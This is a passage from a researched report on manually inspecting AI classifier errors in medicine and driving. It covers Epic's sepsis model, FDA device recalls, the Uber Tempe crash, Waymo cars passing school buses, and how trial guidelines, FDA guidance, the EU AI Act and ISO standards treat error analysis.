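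Clinicians could have found this problem before release by comparing a sample of the model's outputs with the patients' charts. The sample would have had to include predictions that appeared correct, because wrong labels can make errors look like successes. The problem was largely foreseeable, since anyone building a clinical alarm can ask whether a billing code matches what doctors mean by sepsis. Each hospital could also have tested the model on its own past records before turning on the alerts. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly adopt such tools without this local test.

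Testing the Epic sepsis model at one hospital would not have shown how well it worked at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external validations of the model's first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients.

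Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data with a clinical definition of sepsis. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four health systems, a large improvement on the first version, but it still produced many alerts, and only a small share were correct. Its inputs also include medications and procedures, so part of its score may reflect treatment by doctors who already suspect sepsis, much as the pneumothorax network's score reflected chest drains.

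### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls of medical devices that use AI give a broader picture than Epic's model alone. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%) of 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Half of those recalls came within 1.2 years of authorisation. The eventual share will probably be higher, because some of the other 860 devices had not been on the market long enough for their faults to appear.

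Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of clinical performance. One of those 13 studies gave results by sex and two gave results by age, so the public record contains almost none of the subgroup checks that might have exposed hidden stratification. Manufacturers may have done some checks without reporting them.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) used a statistical model to compare devices with and without recalls. Missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. The figure of 13 out of 43 does not show this association by itself, because devices without a recall may lack studies too.

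*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) provides reasonable evidence that weak testing before release is associated with problems afterwards, but it doesn't show that a clinical study would have prevented any particular recall. A company that skips clinical studies may also be careless about other things. Lee, Kramer and colleagues also examined whether recalls were related to a manufacturer being publicly traded, which has nothing to do with how a classifier works.

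Recalls are also a poor measure of classifier errors. A recall can concern a fault in another part of the device, and few of the devices in the 2026 study left the market altogether. Many recalls are voluntary, so a careful manufacturer may recall a product that another would leave in use. A classifier can miss the same kind of patient for years without anyone recalling it, if each miss looks like an ordinary late diagnosis.

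### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. Uber had not released the system to customers but was already testing it on public roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

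The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. According to NTSB findings reported in Bus & Motorcoach News, it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its label for her kept changing, and Smart Cities Dive lists "vehicle" and "other" among the categories.

The changes in classification did more harm than any single wrong label. *Blind Spot*, an account of the investigation, explains that each change reset the tracking, discarding the earlier positions the system needed to detect that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the lane, the system classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. It then reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan.

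By then 1.2 seconds remained before impact, and the car was travelling at 40 miles per hour. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted the operator one second later.

At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. With firm braking (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity), it needs about 23 metres to stop. If the car had braked this hard with 1.2 seconds left, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at only about 11 miles per hour. It would have stopped in time if it had braked at any point in the first four of the 5.6 seconds.

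Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had also not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers. According to Streetsblog USA, Herzberg was about 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, on a stretch that pedestrians had used before.

The operator was the remaining safeguard, and she was looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months earlier, and the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Inspecting a classifier's outputs would not have revealed these management decisions.

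The other faults varied in how easily inspection could have found them. Finding the assumption about crosswalks required no data. Someone listing the ways people cross roads would have thought of jaywalking within minutes, so Uber should have caught the assumption even without hindsight. Uber's developers knew about the disabled brakes because they had disabled them themselves.

The tracking fault would have been harder to find. "Bicycle" is not an absurd label for a person pushing a bicycle, and an inspector looking at single images might have called it a mild error. The danger appears only in a sequence of images, when one label replaces another. Inspectors who reviewed every object whose label changed would probably have noticed the resets, but knowing to review those objects takes some hindsight.

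Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's developers knew about this crash when they revised the software, so good performance on it provides little evidence about how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to pass such buses repeatedly. Nobody was hurt, but the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote in a letter that one car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road (NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). Children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings from Austin, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars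 breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

Waymo gave its own explanation in its recall notice to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

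Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of a similar event in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company installed a correction on all its cars between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses five more times since the company's 5 November letter about the update. It asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, but Waymo declined. Those five cases are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which are stronger evidence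 and brought the district's total to 24.

Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall notice describes only the November software, which every car already had, although many accounts treat the recall as a second repair that also failed.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Such a short test could not rule out occasional failures. Even if the cars had passed 200 trials without a mistake, the rule of three would have ruled out only failure rates above 1.5%. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce several illegal passes a week.

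The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026 and later added a 25 March incident in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the update had adequately fixed the problem, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

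The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The original fault was on the road for about two months, while the period since then covers most of a school year. If, hypothetically, there were 20 passings in the eight weeks before an update and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. But the incidents after the update show that some cause remained.

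### More than one cause

In its recall notice, Waymo linked 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault. The Austin district had documented 19 passings by 20 November. Either some of the 19 had another cause or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, the safety researcher who co-wrote the paper on redefining vehicle safety, objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. This doesn't fit a fault that makes a stopping car set off again.

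The passing on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, at least in part. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove on. By then, four human drivers had passed the bus, and another passed it after the Waymo did.

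School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The human assistant clearly gave a wrong answer, but the software also failed to recognise a school bus with its lights on in clear daylight, and Waymo's design allowed one mistaken word to send the car past the bus.

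The November update was meant to stop the software from prioritizing clearing the road. It could not have prevented a wrong answer from a remote assistant, so the January passing is not evidence that the update failed. Better recognition of bus lights would reduce how often the software has to ask the assistant, and a second opinion before driving on would make a wrong answer less dangerous.

Waymo could probably have found the August fault before release. School buses are a foreseeable hazard with a clear legal rule, and Waymo's cars met enough of them each week to provide thousands of recorded encounters. Engineers could have run the old and new software on the same encounters and looked for cases where only the new version drove on, as the ACAS X researchers did with two collision avoidance systems. They could not have been expected to predict that a change in prediction would interact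 with the feature for priority vehicles, but they could have known to test a new release around school buses. The recall notice does not describe the tests before the August release, so Waymo may have run such tests and missed the fault.

No inspection of the classifier's errors would reveal the remote assistant's mistake, because the classifier's output was a request for help, which most scoring methods would count as a cautious success. Waymo would have had to test the software and its remote staff together to find this weakness.

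### A good average and a repeated failure

When reporters asked about the school buses, Waymo told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury-related crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). These are the company's own claims, and even if they are right, overall crash rates don't measure whether the cars stop for school buses.

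A fleet can be safer overall and still be more dangerous in one situation. Koopman and Widen give the hypothetical example of cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. None of the passings caused a collision, so a crash comparison would not show the danger until a car hit a child.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 (Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The crash counts against the fleet in crash statistics even if the car did better than a person would have. But the estimate for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model. NHTSA is examining how the cars should behave near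 schools, including their speed.

Crash totals also combine different versions of the software. Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million or more miles on earlier versions. Waymo says the August release introduced a fault that earlier software had not shown, which supports Koopman's objection.

Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars are also much worse than human drivers around school buses. By January, about 200 Waymos in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. He puts the human figure at about 1 per 100 cars, based on more than 7,000 violations in a city area of 700,000 people. But taxis spend far more time on the road than private cars. If a Waymo drives for twelve hours a day and a private car for one, their hourly rates are the same. Waymo says it is confident that its cars outperform people around school buses, but testing either claim fairly requires knowing how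 many school buses each group encountered in Austin.

Austin's police compared Waymo with human drivers, noting that about 98% of drivers who received a citation did not receive a second one. This is weak evidence that people learn from a fine and Waymo does not. If about 1% of drivers get a citation in a term purely by chance, only about 0.5% of those would get another in the same term, even if fines had no effect. Waymo's shared software is a more convincing difference, because a fault in one car is a fault in all of them, while correcting one human driver has no equivalent effect on the rest.

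A reader of Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asked whether many fewer deaths might justify more danger in a few rare situations. This is a good question when the only choice is whether to have the fleet, but Austin asked only for a pause at certain hours. That request still covered more than eight hours of each school day, and if Waymo's figures are right, human drivers taking over those trips would have caused more crashes.

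Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as avoiding known bus stops at their scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if children were boarding. These would keep most of the benefit of a safer fleet and don't require finding the cause of the fault first.

### People as a safeguard

In Tempe and Austin, a person was in place to check the classifier's outputs, and the error still got through. Developers often cite this kind of check when people raise concerns about classifier errors. The Tempe operator, who had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, was not watching the road, and the alert gave her only a fifth of a second to respond. In the Austin case, a remote assistant in Michigan was asked directly about the bus and gave the wrong answer.

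Automation bias is a third way for a check to fail, though neither incident is a clear example. The operator had stopped paying attention before there was any output to defer to, and the remote assistant received a question instead of a suggested answer. A radiologist who sees "no fracture" beside an X-ray is more exposed to this bias but has more time to look again.

The sepsis figures show how deference could make a model harmful. Suppose that, without the model, staff recognise 80% of sepsis cases in time. The model raises an alert in 33% of cases, and staff act on all of those. If they remain just as watchful with the other 67%, they will recognise 80% of them, and the total rises to about 87%. But if x is the share they recognise when there is no alert, the total is

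0.33 + 0.67x

This falls below the original 80% once x is less than about 70%. A modest loss of vigilance would therefore leave patients worse off with the alarm than without it. These figures are invented apart from the 33%, and in practice staff would not act on every alert when seven out of eight are false.

Including a person in a system's design doesn't show how often errors will go uncaught, so that rate needs to be measured separately. A hospital could insert known errors into a trial and count how many the staff notice, with a comparison group that reads the same cases without the software.

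### Missing reports and missing denominators

Austin has the most detailed record of Waymo cars passing school buses, partly because all 519 of its buses have cameras. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a car do it, and a city without cameras might have had just as many incidents and recorded none. Even the known totals are hard to compare, because school districts, news outlets and regulators counted up to different dates. NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a report on a little-known website.

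Missed diagnoses are even harder to count. A bus camera records a violation whether or not anyone complains, but a hospital learns that its software missed a case of sepsis only if someone later compares the software's outputs with patients' records. Wong and colleagues made this comparison for one model years after its release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

Fully investigated cases are also unrepresentative. A death or a video of a child in the road attracts investigators, while a classifier that delays treatment for a few patients in each of many hospitals may not, even if it does more harm in total. Faults that developers fix before release usually leave no public trace, so the public record would show the same ten failures whether inspectors had caught 90 of 100 faults or none of ten.

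## How far error inspection is required and practised

The hip-fracture detector could have been evaluated under three different requirements. A requirement to report accuracy would have produced a single figure of 97.5%, from ten errors in 400 images. A requirement to test subgroups would have added scores by fracture type, age and sex, none of which looked alarming. Only a requirement to examine individual errors would have led evaluators to the diseased bones.

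Regulators and standards bodies usually ask for accuracy and often for subgroup results, but they rarely ask anyone to examine individual errors. The table compares two guidelines for reporting clinical trials (CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI), the FDA's draft guidance on medical devices, the European Union's AI Act, and two documents on road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

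| Document | Report accuracy | Test subgroups | Examine individual errors | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI | If accuracy is a trial outcome | Encouraged | Yes, or justify not doing so | Voluntary |
| FDA guidance | Yes | Yes | Only cases that the software rejects as low quality | Non-binding draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No, but another article covers groups | No | Law, with duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
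| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Against targets the developer sets | By driving scenario | By cause of unsafe behaviour | Voluntary |

### Trial guidelines

CONSORT is a 25-item checklist for reporting randomised trials, and many medical journals endorse it. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for trials of AI. Under item 19, researchers should describe the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or justify not doing such an analysis. SPIRIT-AI, the companion guideline for trial protocols, covers plans for the same analysis.

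Item 19 is in the checklist's section on harms, where a drug trial would list side effects. This placement makes sense because a classifier can harm some patients even when a trial's main result is good. But the guideline lets investigators decide what counts as a performance error, which can range from a slight drop in accuracy to a failure to produce an output. It also encourages them to compare error rates across population subgroups but does not require it.

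Item 19 of CONSORT-AI lets researchers give a reason for not analysing error cases, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the rule when their audit paper calls this analysis a minimum reporting requirement. The guideline also applies only to randomised trials, which were rare when its developers wrote it. In May 2019, they found 316 AI trials in the US registry, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results. The hip-fracture study tested its model on stored images, so CONSORT-AI would not have applied to it.

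### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit before they sell an AI-enabled device. It warns that acceptable performance in some subgroups may mask poor performance in others, a problem known as hidden stratification. It also warns that a model can learn features of the study data that are unrelated to the disease, especially when different groups of patients come from different hospitals.

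The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan subgroup analyses before the validation study. Its suggested subgroups include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment and, where it matters, the user's skill. It also says that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

These recommendations would catch many of the failures described in earlier sections. Results by site might have exposed the pneumonia model's reliance on which hospital took the image. But the manufacturer has to choose the disease variables, and would leave out Paget's disease if it hadn't thought of it. The draft also recommends only "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, which need not be enough for a statistically reliable result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If the software detects the disease in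 all 30 patients in a subgroup, its true miss rate there could still be about 10%.

The FDA's draft comes closest to asking for case-by-case inspection in its advice on image quality. Some devices reject poor images before they reach the classifier, and the FDA wants manufacturers to analyse the rejected cases to check that they are not just the difficult ones. The draft's example is two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease but reject different numbers of images.

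Suppose 100 out of 1,000 photographs are difficult, and the model is right on 60% of those and 95% of the others. An app that answers every time is 91.5% accurate. An app that rejects 80 of the difficult photographs is 94.2% accurate on the rest, although it gives 48 fewer correct answers. Only someone who looks at the rejected photographs can tell whether the second app is better or just avoids hard cases.

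Progress on the guidance has been slow. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's second-priority list. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but the agency had made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will contain only recommendations, and manufacturers will be able to use other approaches.

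### Inspection after release

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a separate discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. Exhaustive testing may be impractical for these devices because their inputs and outputs vary so much. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include clinicians reviewing a sample of outputs.

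This would make manual inspection a regular part of oversight, but patients would already be exposed to the errors. Suppose a device produces 10,000 outputs a month, one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and clinicians review 100 random outputs a month. On average, they would see the first dangerous output after ten months, and by then the device would have produced about 100. Reviewing outputs that doctors overruled, or those with low confidence, could find the problem sooner.

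### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but sets no numerical minimum. In the instructions for use, developers have to declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. They also have to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems.

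The hip-fracture detector's developers could therefore declare an accuracy of 97.5% without anyone looking at the ten errors. Other parts of the Act require somewhat more. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the system's performance on specific groups of people where appropriate, and Article 9 requires developers to identify foreseeable risks and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A careful developer would probably inspect errors to meet these duties, but a table of scores could be enough.

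None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act leaves road vehicles mostly to separate legislation.

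### Known and unknown driving scenarios

In conventional car software, "inspection" means reading the code. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in vehicles, relies on such methods because its premise is that a rigorous development process reduces failures to an acceptable level. It sets no maximum error rate. Salay and Czarnecki examined the 83 software methods it recommends and weighted each by the strength of the recommendation. By this weighting, only 26% of the verification methods remain usable when nobody can interpret how a program works, even with a complete specification, compared with 97% of the testing methods. Engineers cannot read a neural network like ordinary code, so studying its outputs has to replace much of the code reading.

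ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. But a camera and classifier can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of failure under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them.

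The hypothetical pedestrian detector from the section on failure search illustrates the scheme. It missed 2% of pedestrians in fog and 30% in low sun. Suppose its engineers have tested it in fog but haven't thought of low sun.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Clear view | Fog |
| Unknown | Untested conditions that the detector handles well | Low sun |

To shrink the area of known unsafe scenarios, engineers look for the "triggering conditions" that lead to unsafe behaviour, then improve the system or restrict where the car may drive. They test again until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set in advance. To shrink the area of unknown unsafe scenarios, they can search for new ones using long test drives, randomised simulations and data from cars on the road. A scenario they discover is then known but unsafe until a successful repair makes it safe.

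Discovering an unsafe scenario does not by itself make the car safer. In the example, fog accounts for 2 misses in every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and low sun for 3. If the engineers eliminate every miss in fog, they will have no known unsafe scenarios left, but 60% of the risk will remain. When they then discover low sun, their list of known hazards will grow but the risk will stay the same. A regulator who judged the car by the length of that list would wrongly conclude that it was safe after the fix and that it became more dangerous after the discovery.

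The unknown unsafe area is hard to measure because nobody can list what is in it. A random test drive would need about 10,000 encounters for a 95% chance of including even one miss in low sun. But engineers can estimate how much danger they have yet to discover. If they sort the failures from n random encounters into kinds, and N₁ kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter reveals a new kind of failure is roughly

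N₁ / n

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next encounter will produce a kind of failure not seen before. If 100,000 encounters produce 12 kinds of failure, five of which occur only once, that chance is about 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. Someone has to inspect the failures manually to decide which are of the same kind. The encounters must also be random, so engineers can't apply the estimate to scenarios they chose themselves.

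A software update can make a safe scenario unsafe, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with stopped school buses, so engineers have to recheck which scenarios are safe in each new version.

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki noted that the draft SOTIF standard considered performance limits for the whole vehicle but gave no specific requirements for developing the software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI components directly, including their safety requirements, training data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in use. In a safety analysis, engineers start with an unsafe output and look for its possible causes, such as a gap in the training data, so the work resembles error inspection. But they can do it on paper, using outputs they imagine instead of ones they have observed. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

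### What published trials report

CONSORT-AI has the most direct requirement to analyse errors, and several reviews have checked whether researchers follow it. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the guideline. This score hides individual omissions, as accuracy does. A report that left out only the error analysis would still meet 13 of the 14 items and score 93%.

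Reviews that looked at item 19 separately found much lower compliance. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 36.5% of reports met it. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 74 reports, of which 27 would have met the item. None of the applicable reports properly described how researchers handled poor-quality inputs, so readers can't tell whether difficult cases were left out. These trials studied generative AI, so the figure may differ for classifiers.

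*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* covered 35 trials through 19 published reports and 21 protocols. It found a consistent lack of information on how researchers identify and analyse performance errors. The protocols lacked this information too, so the omission often seems to begin at the planning stage rather than when reports are cut for length.

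These reviews measure reporting, so they may miss error analyses that researchers did but never published. They may also count analyses in which nobody looked at individual errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a plan for a further review, counts exploratory error analysis, subgroup analysis or adversarial testing as a performance error analysis, so a table of accuracy by age group would qualify. The share of trials in which someone examined individual errors could therefore be well below 36.5%.

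Weak enforcement probably explains part of the gap. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the 65 trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI, and only 10 of the trials said they had used it. Reports also often omitted the algorithm's version, and without it a hospital can't tell whether an error analysis applies to the version it is buying.

### What developers say

Interviews suggest why developers miss failures before release. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Teams struggled to predict which groups their products would fail, and some learned of problems only from users' complaints. Many had no record of each person's race, age or similar attributes, so they could not calculate scores by group.

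Limited access to experts is another obstacle. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners working on high-stakes uses of AI, such as health care. Of these, 92% had experienced a data problem that caused harm later in the project, and 43% had experienced one caused by a lack of subject knowledge.

Some teams examine failures systematically. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers, including some who worked on autonomous vehicles. Engineers described studying failures from live use and adding them to the test data for later versions. This is a good way to stop a known failure from returning, but it starts after release. The engineers also valued trying out ideas quickly, and reviewing individual cases slows that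 down.

These three studies are several years old and rely on what participants told interviewers. Many participants worked on products where mistakes rarely injure anyone. None of the studies measured how many teams read through a model's wrong outputs before releasing it.

### Should inspection be mandatory?

The best argument for requiring inspection is that it takes little effort compared with the harm that undetected failures could do. At ten minutes per case, a specialist can review 100 errors in about 17 hours, and in the hip-fracture audit ten errors were enough to suggest a failure mode. Developers who only have to report averages have no reason to inspect errors, and they have a commercial reason not to, because they may have to disclose any failure mode they find.

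That same incentive could turn a mandatory inspection into a formality. A company could have a junior employee glance at a few errors and report finding no pattern. A regulator would have trouble proving the inspection inadequate, because a careful inspector may also find nothing. The 15 students in Johnson and colleagues' experiment often disagreed about what the same group of errors had in common, so a rule can't require inspectors to reach a particular finding. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about failure modes and effects analysis, which has known problems with reproducibility and completeness. They recommend using it to guide critical thinking, not to decide whether a system is acceptable.

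Manufacturers also object to uniform rules. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked the FDA to replace the "one-size-fits-all" approach in its draft guidance with one that treats simpler devices differently. Two major trade associations also called the draft partly redundant with existing guidance (McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*). These complaints concern the draft as a whole, but they would also apply to mandatory inspection. A regulator could address them by requiring inspection only where a wrong output can cause serious injury and exempting simple, low-risk devices.

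Findings are hard to standardise, but that is a weaker reason not to standardise the procedure. A regulator could require developers to report how many errors they had, how they chose which ones to review, who reviewed them and what categories they used. It could also require two specialists to review the errors separately and report where they disagreed. Most usefully, developers could give the wrong outputs to an outside reviewer, with patients' details removed. Companies would then have more reason to inspect their errors carefully, because the reviewer might find a pattern they had missed.

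Such a rule would have to fit with the FDA's advice that developers should not see the test data or adjust the model in response to the results. An inspector outside the development team could review the model's errors on the final test set and describe the failure mode to the developers without sharing the images. The developers could then look for similar cases in their own data.
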